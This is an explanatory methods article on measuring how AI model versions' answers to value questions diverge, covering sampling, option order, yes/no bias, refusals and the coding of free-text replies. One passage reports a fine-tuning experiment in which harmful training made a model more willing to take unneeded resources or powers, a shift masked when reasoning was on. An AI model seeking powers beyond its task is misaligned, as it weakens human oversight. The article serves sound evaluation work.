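# Divergence measures for comparing how AI model versions answer value questions

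## What an answer distribution is and what comparing two versions involves

A divergence is a number that measures how far apart two probability distributions are, with zero meaning they are equal and larger values meaning they are further apart. Researchers can use divergences to check whether a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions about values differently from one version to the next. Developers update these models often, and an update meant to improve coding can also change the answers a user gets on immigration or privacy. To measure the change, a tester asks both versions the same question many times, counts how often each version gives each answer, and computes the divergence between the two sets of frequencies. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as the same model and how large a divergence chance alone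 would produce.

### Why one answer per version is not enough

The example used throughout is an invented question, "How often may an employer read staff e-mail?" The possible answers are (1) never, (2) rarely, (3) sometimes and (4) always. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software that runs it usually draws from those probabilities at random, so the same question can get different answers. If version A of a model gives the four answers with probabilities 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, a tester who asks it twice gets the same answer both times with probability 0.10² + 0.40² + 0.40² + 0.10² = 0.34. The two answers differ about two times in three, even though the model has not changed.

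Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, set it to 0.1 and put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The answers differed between the two versions 27% of the time, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. The gap is wide enough to establish that GPT-3.5's answers had changed overall, but it does not identify which questions they changed on, since any single mismatch may be due to chance.

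Asking a model the same question many times gets around this. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the same sentence with a missing word 100 times, each time in a new chat. They used the counts to estimate each model's probabilities. Their sentences test word choice, not values, but the same method of collecting answers works for value questions.

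Asking a question many times and keeping only the most common answer can hide changes between versions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) gives a two-option example in which a model's probabilities move from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.4 and 0.6. The top answer stays the same, but the minority answer becomes four times as frequent. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports a similar change in practice. The original model put over 95% of its probability on one value in eight of nine political questions. After fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised data set) on preferences for sports teams, the answers were more spread out. On some questions they only widened around the old peak, which a record of top answers would not show, and on others their centre moved several points away.

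### Value questions, versions and distributions

A *value question* calls for a judgement about what is good, right or preferable, not only for a fact. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) contrast the value question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" with the factual question "What is the current immigration rate?" Many of the 8,100 prompts they started from were purely factual, so they filtered these out before drawing a sample of 550 questions.

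A *version* is one fixed state of a model. A *checkpoint* is a version that developers save during training, and the *reference version* is the one against which a tester compares the others. A product name doesn't reliably identify a version. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the same policies twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, and found three changes in the services while their names stayed the same. Mistral's chatbot gave milder scores from the day its interface changed, and its confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 5 answered more neutrally on five days in one week and then returned to its usual level, but neither the interface nor the model's replies about itself indicated the change.

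A more exact identifier helps, but it does not fully establish which version was tested. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's moral answers halved over seven weeks, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places, even though the model's recorded identifier had not changed. The data were not enough to determine what had changed on the provider's side. When someone else hosts the model, its version is therefore partly an assumption, and testers should at least record the dates of the answers.

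The *answer distribution* is the set of probabilities that one version will give each possible answer to one question under fixed settings. The probabilities add up to 1. A tester who cannot read them directly has to estimate them from counts. If 37 of 100 replies are "rarely", the estimate for that answer is 0.37, but another hundred replies from the same version might well give 0.43.

Settings need to be fixed because they can determine whether a difference between two versions shows up. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful, then measured how often it turned down resources or powers that its task did not need. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, its rate was indistinguishable from that of a copy trained only on correct advice.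 With reasoning switched off, the same model's rate was 30 percentage points lower than the copy's. Kaplan therefore treats the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), temperature and reasoning setting together as what is being tested. A comparison that changes both the version and the reasoning setting cannot separate their effects.

A *divergence* takes two answer distributions and returns one number. Four are in common use. Kullback–Leibler, Jensen–Shannon and total variation treat the answers as unordered labels, while the Wasserstein distance also depends on how far probability has moved along the answer scale.

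### Four possible successors to version A

The table lists four hypothetical updates to version A, with made-up probabilities for each answer to the e-mail question.

| Version | 1 never | 2 rarely | 3 sometimes | 4 always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| E | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

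In B, a fifth of all answers has moved two steps up the scale, from "rarely" to "always", so the model is now more permissive towards employers. In C, the same share has moved two steps down, from "sometimes" to "never". In D, a fifth has moved only one step up, from "rarely" to "sometimes".

In E, all the probability on "never" and "always" has moved to the middle, so users no longer get either extreme answer. The average position is still exactly halfway between "rarely" and "sometimes".

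Single answers would be almost useless for telling these cases apart. One answer from A and one from D disagree 66% of the time, as often as two answers from A. For A and E the figure is 60%, so a tester who counted mismatches on this question would rate answers from E as more similar to A's than a second set of answers from A.

### From human surveys to model versions

Comparing answer distributions grew out of research into which people a model's answers resemble. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a data set called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. For each question, they took the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters, left out the refusal option, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and measured the Wasserstein distance to the answers of the US public and of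 60 groups within it. They chose Wasserstein because the answer options for most poll questions have an order.

A few months later, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did much the same across countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using GlobalOpinionQA, a data set of 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence), but noted that the method would work with any other measure. Researchers still use both measures to compare models with human data. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two with equal weight.

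The formulas also work when neither distribution comes from people, so they can compare two versions of one model. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) applies Jensen–Shannon to a single model's answer distributions, and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou use Jensen–Shannon and total variation to compare a model's answers before and after it reads what other supposed participants chose. Version studies have often reported simpler figures. Chen and colleagues counted mismatches, and Bhatia and colleagues subtracted the earlier probability of each stance from the later one.

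One could also compare versions by measuring each version's distance to a survey of people and checking whether that distance changed. Durmus and colleagues did something close to this when they varied the amount of training on human feedback, and they found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. That finding doesn't establish how far the answers themselves had moved. Suppose a survey of office staff gave exactly the same answer distribution as version A. Because B and C are mirror images, they would be equally far from the staff on any of the four measures, and a tester who looked only at those distances would conclude that replacing B with C changes nothing.

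Comparing versions directly avoids that mistake but removes the human target, which was the only reason to read a small distance as success. That reading was doubtful even with a target. Santurkar and colleagues called their data set a probe, not a benchmark, and pointed out that matching some groups more closely, on racist views for example, would be undesirable. Between two versions, a distance of zero means that the answers stayed the same, including the bad ones, and a large distance may come from fixing bad answers. The distance also has no plus or minus sign, so it is the same for B and for C.

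Comparing two versions of a model, rather than a model with people, also affects how refusals and sampling error should be handled. OpinionQA handles refusals separately, which is reasonable when the question is whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Between versions, however, refusal can be the main change. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the poll questions in March 2023 and 22.1% in June, and a distribution over the remaining answers would omit that drop. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares a model with a human survey, treats 100 replies as a fixed quantity and not as a sample with its own error. That is hard to defend when comparing versions, because both distributions usually come from samples and either can shift by chance.

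### The steps of a comparison

A full comparison runs through eight steps, and each one forces a decision that the final report should state.

1. Fix the versions and their settings. The tester has to choose the reference version, and the obvious choice is not always the best. Kaplan used a copy of the model trained on correct advice, not the untouched original, because any fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour and the aim was to isolate the harmful content.
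2. Choose the value questions and the form of the answer. Multiple choice is easy to count, whereas free text is closer to what users see. For multiple choice it also matters whether the options have an order.
3. Collect the answers. Where a provider exposes the model's probabilities, the tester can read them off. Otherwise the decision is how many times to ask. Bhatia and colleagues took five replies per question and averaged over 50 questions on a topic; a tester who wants a verdict on a single question needs far more.
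4. Sort the replies into a category scheme, a fixed list of answer categories that is the same for both versions. Someone must decide whether refusal has its own category, and who or what does the sorting.
5. Compute a divergence for each question. The choice depends mainly on whether a move from "rarely" to "always" should count for more than a move from "rarely" to "sometimes".
6. Compare the reference version with itself, using two independent samples. The divergence between them shows how large a number arises with no change at all, and the tester decides how far above that level a result must lie before it counts.
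7. Summarise over questions and, where there are several, over checkpoints. An average is compact, but one large change among a hundred questions can vanish in it.
8. Find the direction of each change and read the replies behind it. Here the tester needs a figure that keeps its sign, such as the change in the share of "always" answers, and also a stated view of which answers would be worse. The divergence supplies neither.

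## Collecting comparable answers from two versions

A tester can get the answer distribution for a multiple-choice question by reading the probabilities the model gives to the option letters, or by asking the question many times and counting the replies. The two methods can give different distributions for the same version, so a comparison should use one method throughout. It should also keep every setting the same, because a change in option order or reasoning settings can look like a change in values.

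### Reading the letters or counting the replies

To read the probabilities, the tester lists the options under the letters A to D, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and looks up how likely each letter is to come next. The tester then usually keeps only the letters' probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, as described in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). If a model gives the four letters 0.05, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, and the other half of its probability to other words, rescaling produces 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10.

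Models produce text in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the same answer can begin with different tokens. For example, "Yes" with a space before it is a different token from "Yes" without one. *RBCorr* (2026) adds the probabilities of the two tokens. A tester who looked up only one of them could mistake a shift in probability between the two for a change of opinion.

Reading the probabilities of the answer letters takes one short request per question and involves no sampling error, but not every provider makes them available. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can see all its probabilities. For hosted models, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used the probabilities of the answers "1" to "5" where it could get them, as with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, and otherwise took ten replies at temperature 1. OpenAI's interface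 returned only the five most likely tokens to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, so they had to fill in a value for any missing letter. If a letter drops out of the top five after an update, part of the measured change comes from that filled-in value.

Counting replies works with any model that replies, but it takes more requests. Collecting 100 replies to each of 100 questions from two versions takes 20,000 requests.

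Since September 2026, some providers have also offered *decision models*, which return a probability for each point of a rating scale and write no text. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave fourteen of them a 68-question survey 100 times each, for a total of $1.27. One of the fourteen, GPT-6 Luna, is also available as an ordinary text model, but the two interfaces received the survey in different forms, so the study could not isolate the effect of the interface. Until that effect is measured, a tester should not compare one version's decision probabilities with another version's counted replies.

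Letter probabilities and counted replies can disagree because a chat model doesn't always begin its reply with a letter. It may start with "I think" or "As an AI", and the letter probabilities then describe replies it rarely gives. *My Answer is C* (2024) reported this mismatch on opinion-poll questions. *Look at the Text* (2024) measured its effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by its first token and 50.8% by its written answers, whereas Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored 53.2% and 53.6%. These are small, old models, but the size of the gap depends on the model, and an update could change it too. If a new version learns to open with a polite phrase, its letter probabilities may change while its written answers stay the same. Rescaling the letter probabilities hides this problem, so the tester should record their total first.

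When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of each letter depends on that reasoning, which differs from one run to the next. A single reading of the probabilities then describes only one chain of reasoning, so the tester still has to repeat the question.

Researchers can also ask a model to state the percentages itself. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) does this because earlier work had found that stated percentages match human opinion better than letter probabilities do. That finding supports using stated percentages to imitate a survey, but they are unsuitable for comparing versions because a model's estimate of a distribution need not match how often it gives each answer.

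Counting replies is therefore the better default for finding out what users receive. A developer with many checkpoints to compare can use letter probabilities instead, if they agree with a sample of counted replies from each version.

### Wording, system prompt and temperature

Both versions should receive exactly the same text, including the system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the user's message). Each question should start a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Some programs add their own text. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang first questioned Gemini 3 Flash through a client program and then sent requests directly. The model's position on a moral dilemma differed between the two by 0.335 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. A tester who collects one version's answers in a chat application and the other's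 through a programming interface could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the update.

Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measured how far models lean towards "yes" or "no" regardless of content. Every combination of model and language leaned towards "no" on plain questions, but the lean changed direction in 19 of 48 combinations when the questions were negative ("Isn't it...?"). A tester's correction for one wording may therefore be wrong for another.

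When the answer is a single token, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table applies this to three of the versions from the e-mail example.

| Version | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 0.10, 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
| D | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
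| E | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |

A low temperature can hide one change and exaggerate another of the same size. At temperature 0.1, the total variation distance between A and E, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, falls from 0.20 to almost zero, so the two are nearly impossible to tell apart. The distance between A and D rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

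Testers cannot choose the temperature for many current models. Huang reports that interfaces for reasoning models reject any temperature other than the default of 1, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families at the provider's default. Temperature 1 is therefore the practical choice when one of the versions is a recent hosted model, and letter probabilities normally correspond to sampling at that temperature too.

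### Option order

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. They shuffled the answer options but kept the letter labels in alphabetical order. On a question with k options, a model that responded only to content would choose "A" 1/k of the time. They defined *A-bias* as the departure from that share and found it in all 43 models, most strongly in those with a few billion parameters or fewer. When they averaged over the option orders, the answers of models without chat training were spread almost evenly across the options.

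Later results were milder in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, where most of the smaller models favoured certain answer positions but the larger ones did not, and large models were about as consistent across paraphrases as people were. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) still found position effects on individual questions when it asked every question of a social-bias test with its three options in each rotation. Using one fixed order changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but the answers to 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and a definite answer because of position alone. A tester who wants to know which questions changed therefore needs to balance the order even if the average looks stable.

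Suppose an update leaves version A's values unchanged but, in 20% of its replies, makes the model pick whichever option is listed first. The table shows what a tester would measure.

| Orders used | 1 never | 2 rarely | 3 sometimes | 4 always | Total variation from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Forward and reversed | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
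| Four rotations, or all 24 orders | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

With one fixed order, the model appears to have become stricter with employers. Reversing the scale for half the replies removes that false direction but still leaves too many answers at both ends. Rotating the options puts each one first equally often and removes most of the effect. The distribution is still flatter than it should be, because replies that depend only on position now spread evenly over the options. The same mechanism pulled the averages of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues towards uniform. Averaging therefore cannot by itself establish that the model's values became more mixed. The tester should also count how often the model chose the first-listed option. In this example it did so 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect.

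The number of possible orders grows quickly, from 2 for two options to 24 for four and 720 for six. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped at 50 orders for OpenAI's models because of the cost. Rotating the options requires only k orders for k options, but it breaks up an ordered scale, so that "always" may come just before "never". *Stance Drift* (2026) kept the natural order for its agreement scale and repeated the test in reverse, which changed a summary figure only from 0.570 to 0.584. Using just these two orders is reasonable for an ordered scale if the tester also rotates the options on some questions to check for a pull towards the ends of the list.

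Neither telling the model that the options are in random order nor asking it to think step by step solves the problem, according to *GYROval* (2026). *GYROval* concludes that changing the order is the only workable remedy for hosted models that return text. Both versions should receive the same orders, with the same number of replies for each.

### Yes-or-no questions and other formats

Reordering the options cannot fully correct a yes-or-no question, because a model may favour the word itself. Huang tested ten recent models in 23 configurations, mostly on 18 moral dilemmas, by asking "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same action. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" endorses it. The study uses two quantities:

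- z = p₊ + p₋ − 1, which estimates the model's position on the action;
- b = p₊ − p₋, which estimates how far the form of the answer pulls it towards "yes" (positive) or "no" (negative).

A model that answered "no" to everything would have p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1. Its position z would be 0 and its bias b would be −1.

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias (b) of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first. By comparing this with the result when "no" came first, Huang attributed −0.70 of the bias to the word and −0.21 to the position. The estimates for this model come from fewer usable replies than planned, but the bias is very large. Claude Sonnet 5 had a b of +0.07 or +0.12, depending on the reasoning setting.

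The difference matters to anyone switching from one model to the other. On a dilemma where both were evenly divided (z = 0), values of −0.91 and +0.07 would give "yes" shares of about 5% and 54% to the question "Do you approve?". The total variation would be 0.49 even though the models held the same position. Asking both forms of the question and averaging the endorsement rates would give 50% for each model.

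That correction also depends on how the question is worded. GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off had a b of only −0.08, but when neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", its answers still leaned toward approving whatever the question asked about, by 0.42 on the same scale. When Huang reworded the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", the lean fell to 0.13, and the uncertainty range included zero. Testers should therefore prefer questions with substantive options, such as "never" and "rarely", where the topic allows.

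The answer format (multiple choice, agreement scale or free text) can also determine the result. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* compared three small models on the same content in all three formats. Mistral-7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text, partly because models more often declined to commit to an answer in free text. A comparison of versions in one format therefore supports a conclusion only about that format, and a change between versions is more convincing if it appears in two formats.

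### Reasoning on or off

Kaplan's fine-tuning experiment gives the clearest evidence that a reasoning setting can hide a change. It covered several shares of harmful advice in the training data besides three-quarters. Kaplan measured how often the model turned down unneeded resources or powers, using 30 self-interest questions in six wordings each. For each share, the table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, from the copy trained only on correct advice.

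| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −42.9 |

If a tester sorts the replies into "declined" and "did not decline", the two shifts at 75% are total variation distances of 0.012, which is within the noise, and 0.304. Both distances compare the same two sets of weights. The exact size is less certain than the contrast. A separate run with the same prompt and no reasoning allowed found a shift of 20.9 points. With 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences), the shift was 4.7 points.

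Kaplan offers three possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed the model's direct answers. Reasoning may also restore behaviour learned in the original safety training. Finally, reasoning raised the score of the model trained on correct advice to about 97%, which leaves little room for differences, although that cannot explain a 30-point gap.

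Kaplan concludes that results with reasoning off, rather than on, show what training did. If the first explanation is right, this conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because training would have affected one way of answering much more than the other. Readings of the model's internal state moved with the harmful share, but Kaplan took those with reasoning off too. It is safer to test both settings and report a divergence for each, with the setting users get as the main result.

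Two models run at the same reasoning-effort setting may still do different amounts of reasoning. Huang found that at "low" effort, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Luna used none in 60.5%. Testers should record how many reasoning tokens each version used, as well as the setting they requested.

Researchers also need a rule for replies that reach the token limit without an answer. In the main runs, Kaplan discarded any reply that reached 8,000 tokens without an answer and asked again, up to three times. In a later experiment, which cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and then made the model answer, the model trained on 75% harmful advice showed a detectable shift of 4.4 points. Discarding the longest replies in the main runs may have hidden part of the change.

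### What to do with refusals

When a model declines to answer, the tester can either count refusal as a category or drop the refusals and rescale the shares of the other answers to sum to 1. Suppose a new version refuses the e-mail question 80% of the time and otherwise answers exactly as version A did. Counting refusals gives a total variation of 0.80, and dropping them gives zero. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the change in what users receive, while the second measures the change in the opinions the model gives when it does answer. Dropping refusals also reduces 100 replies to about 20, which makes the second figure much less precise.

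Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's response rate to poll questions dropped between March and June 2023. They put the questions in multiple-choice form, added an instruction to pick the single best option, and used the default system prompt. In the example they print, the March version answered that the United States would become less important in the world, and the June version declined to answer on the grounds that the question was subjective.

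The response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, so the share of non-answers rose by 75.5 percentage points. The total variation over the pooled replies is therefore at least 0.755, however the other answers changed. Dropping the non-answers leaves about 1,470 of the 1,506 questions for March and 333 for June. March lacked answers to about 36 questions, so the two versions have between 297 and 333 answered questions in common, roughly a fifth of the survey. There is no reason to think the questions the June version still answered represent the rest, so even a divergence of zero on them would not show how the versions compare on the other four-fifths.

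GPT-3.5, by contrast, answered almost every question in both months, and its response rate rose by 2%, so a tester who tracked only refusals would have seen almost no change. Yet 27% of its answers differed between the two versions, far more than between two runs of either one. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, so most of those differences probably reflect a change in the model's most likely answer. In their separate test of 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4 refused more often over time and GPT-3.5 less often. GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2% and then 8%.

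Refusals, unreadable replies and replies that ran out of tokens need separate counts, because a missing answer is not always a refusal. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to put a yes or no in square brackets, and the share of replies that followed the format fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June version changed the capitalization. A program that accepts only the exact format would have discarded nearly all the June answers. In Huang's study, software flagged 121 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals, but 118 of them were serious answers that declined to put a moral question on a numerical scale.

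Refusal can also depend on the other settings. In two of Huang's configurations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 471 and 479 of 480 rating requests about two veterinary dilemmas. It refused none in a third configuration, which allowed a fixed budget for reasoning. If the reasoning setting differs between versions, the tester may therefore see a near-total change in refusals that the update didn't cause.

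The best practice is to report each version's refusal rate together with two divergences, one that counts refusals as a category and one that excludes them. The second should include the number of replies used to calculate it. When either version refuses often, it also needs an explicit warning that it covers only part of the behaviour.

### A record of settings

The table lists what a tester should record for each version. If any entry differs between the versions, the tester should report the difference next to the result, because the divergence includes its effect.

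| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Version | Full model identifier, provider or server, and dates of collection |
| Method | Letter probabilities, counted replies or a decision interface; for letters, their total probability before rescaling |
| Prompt | Complete text and language, system prompt, any text that a client program adds, and whether each question starts a new conversation |
| Options | Answer format, labels, every order used, replies per order, and how often the model chose the first-listed option |
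| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling settings, and number of replies per question |
| Reasoning | Setting requested, reasoning tokens used, token limit, and the rule for replies that reach it |
| Missing answers | Separate counts of refusals, unreadable replies and unfinished replies for each question |
| Treatment of refusals | Whether each reported divergence includes them, and how many replies it rests on |

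## Turning free-text answers into categories

Nearly every long free-text reply is unique, so a divergence computed on raw replies is almost uninformative. The tester first has to sort both versions' replies into the same set of categories. A *coder*, either a person or another model, can assign each reply to a category from a fixed list, or software can group similar replies into clusters. Sorting can hide a real change between versions, and it can also create a false one if the tester treats the two versions' replies differently.

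### Why the formulas fail on raw text

Suppose a model answers the e-mail question in a short paragraph that involves 20 choices between two equally likely wordings. It can then produce about a million (2²⁰) different paragraphs that all say the same thing. If a tester takes two samples of 100 replies from this one version, the chance that any reply in the first sample matches any reply in the second word for word is about 1%. If none match, the total variation between the samples is 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1 bit, the highest possible values, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. The true value of all three is zero, because both samples come from the same version.

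Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *MAUVE* when comparing machine-written text with human text. They point out that KL is often infinite for open-ended writing because each source can produce texts that the other cannot. They also note that the set of possible texts is too large to sum over.

Using the model's probabilities instead of counting replies doesn't help much either. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If an update swapped the first two probabilities, the total variation over exact texts would be 0.10. Adding up the probabilities of texts with the same meaning gives 0.9 for Paris both before and after the update, so the total variation is zero.

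### Using a fixed category scheme

A fixed category scheme suits a tester who knows roughly which answers to expect and wants to compare several versions over time. Bhatia and colleagues used one to follow small open models through training, in five steps:

1. They had GPT-4o rephrase the collected prompts as questions, grouped them by topic with clustering software, and picked 11 topics on which people disagree, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They drew 50 questions from each, which makes 550.
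2. They collected five replies to each question at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 256 tokens per reply.
3. They gave GPT-4o the question, the reply and the name of the topic, and asked whether the reply supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. They recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to each of the three options, rescaled to sum to 1.
4. They averaged these probabilities over the five replies to get a distribution for each question, and over the 50 questions to get one for each topic.
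5. Two of the authors checked 100 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

GPT-4o classifies each reply by its stance on the topic, not on the question, so "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing immigration. This lets the researchers average answers to questions that point in opposite directions. The method works well for the death penalty but less well for "family and relationship values", because the coding prompt gives only that name and leaves GPT-4o to determine which family values a reply would have to support.

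Other schemes tie their categories more closely to the questions. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* used a model to sort free-text replies into the original multiple-choice options. Kaplan wrote categories for each group of questions. When a question offered the model extra resources or powers, the coder labelled the reply as seeking them, declining them or hedging.

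A scheme also needs somewhere to put replies that don't answer the question. Kaplan's coder had no such category, so it gave a stance to replies that had misunderstood the question, for example by discussing the user's situation instead of the model's own. Setting those replies aside left the main findings intact, but three marginal results could no longer be told apart from zero. A scheme for the e-mail question might look like this, with invented replies as examples:

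| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Rejects all reading | "Staff e-mail is private, full stop." |
| Rarely | Allows it only for an exceptional reason | "Only if a court orders it." |
| Sometimes | Allows routine reading within limits | "Spot checks are fine if staff know about them." |
| Always | Allows it without limits | "It's the company's system, so whenever it likes." |
| No position | Discusses the question without choosing | "There are good arguments on each side." |
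| Refusal | Declines to give a view | "I'd rather not take a side on this." |
| Other | Misreads the question or breaks off early | "To set up staff e-mail, first choose a provider." |

The tester should write the rules before seeing any results, because borderline replies are common. One coder might classify "only with a court order" as "never" and another as "rarely", and a rule ensures that coders classify it the same way for both versions.

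### Clustering the replies

Clustering needs no list of expected answers, which makes it useful when the tester doesn't know what a new version might say. The techniques come from work on other problems. Kuhn and colleagues wanted to know how uncertain a model was about its answer, so they needed to count meanings and not wordings. Their rule is that two replies mean the same thing if each one implies the other. To apply it to two versions, a tester would:

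1. pool the replies of both versions to one question and shuffle them;
2. take the first reply as the start of a cluster;
3. compare each further reply with one member of every existing cluster, using a model trained to judge whether one text implies another;
4. add the reply to a cluster if the implication holds in both directions, and otherwise start a new cluster;
5. count how many replies from each version fall into each cluster.

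The comparison has to include the question, since "Paris." on its own does not imply "The capital of France is Paris." When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 replies by hand, the method was right 92.7% of the time on one set of factual questions and 95.5% on another. They added up the model's probabilities within each cluster. A later version of the method, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), can use counts alone, so it also works for hosted models whose probabilities are not available.

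Both studies used factual questions with short answers, and the method will probably do worse on value questions. "Rarely, and only after telling staff" implies "rarely", but not the reverse, so the two-way rule puts them in different clusters. If most replies add a condition of their own, most get their own cluster and the original problem returns. Farquhar and colleagues report a mild case, in which the method separated answers giving a full date from those giving only the year. They also note that long passages are harder to cluster because they make many claims and may agree on only some of them. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) found that the rule can even separate two correct descriptions of heating ice because they order the information differently.

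Pillutla and colleagues clustered texts by *embedding* instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and similar texts tend to get similar numbers. They embedded samples from both sources with GPT-2 Large, clustered them all together, and counted how many texts from each source fell into each cluster. A tester can compute any divergence from these counts. The MAUVE score combines many KL values into one number that equals 1 when the distributions are the same and falls as they differ more, whereas a divergence rises.

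Embeddings reflect more than the opinion in a text. Pillutla and colleagues consider it a strength that their measure detects differences in text length and in how the software samples words, but for a value question both are distractions. Embeddings also group texts by subject, which is why Bhatia and colleagues could use them to sort questions into topics. A reply that argues for reading staff e-mail and one that argues against it share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they may well end up in the same cluster.

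Neither implication-based nor embedding-based clustering is clearly more accurate. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the clusters from several methods with a human rater's clusters. Two implication-based methods and one embedding-based method scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect, and none was consistently best.

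Clustering also makes it harder to track a model over many updates, because adding a third version to the pool can change the clusters and therefore the measured divergence between the first two. A sensible compromise is to cluster a trial sample from both versions, read the clusters, turn the useful ones into a written category scheme, and have a coder apply that scheme to new replies.

A scheme with many categories also needs many more replies. Two samples of 100 replies from the same version typically differ by a total variation of about 0.10 with four equally common categories and about 0.25 with 20.

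### Sorting without knowing the version

The person or program that forms the clusters must not have access to the version labels, because the cluster boundaries could then be drawn wherever the versions happen to differ. In the extreme case, one cluster would hold all the old version's replies and another all the new version's, and the total variation would be 1 whatever the replies said. Clustering each version's replies separately is no better, because someone must then match the two sets of clusters by hand and decide which differences to ignore.

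The same applies to a fixed scheme. A coder who expects the new version to be more permissive may read "with the employee's consent" as "sometimes" in a new reply and "rarely" in an old one. The tester should therefore remove version names, shuffle all the replies together and sort them in one batch. Shuffling matters even when software does the sorting, because the result of the step-by-step procedure above can depend on which replies come first. If all the old replies came first, they would define the clusters for the new ones.

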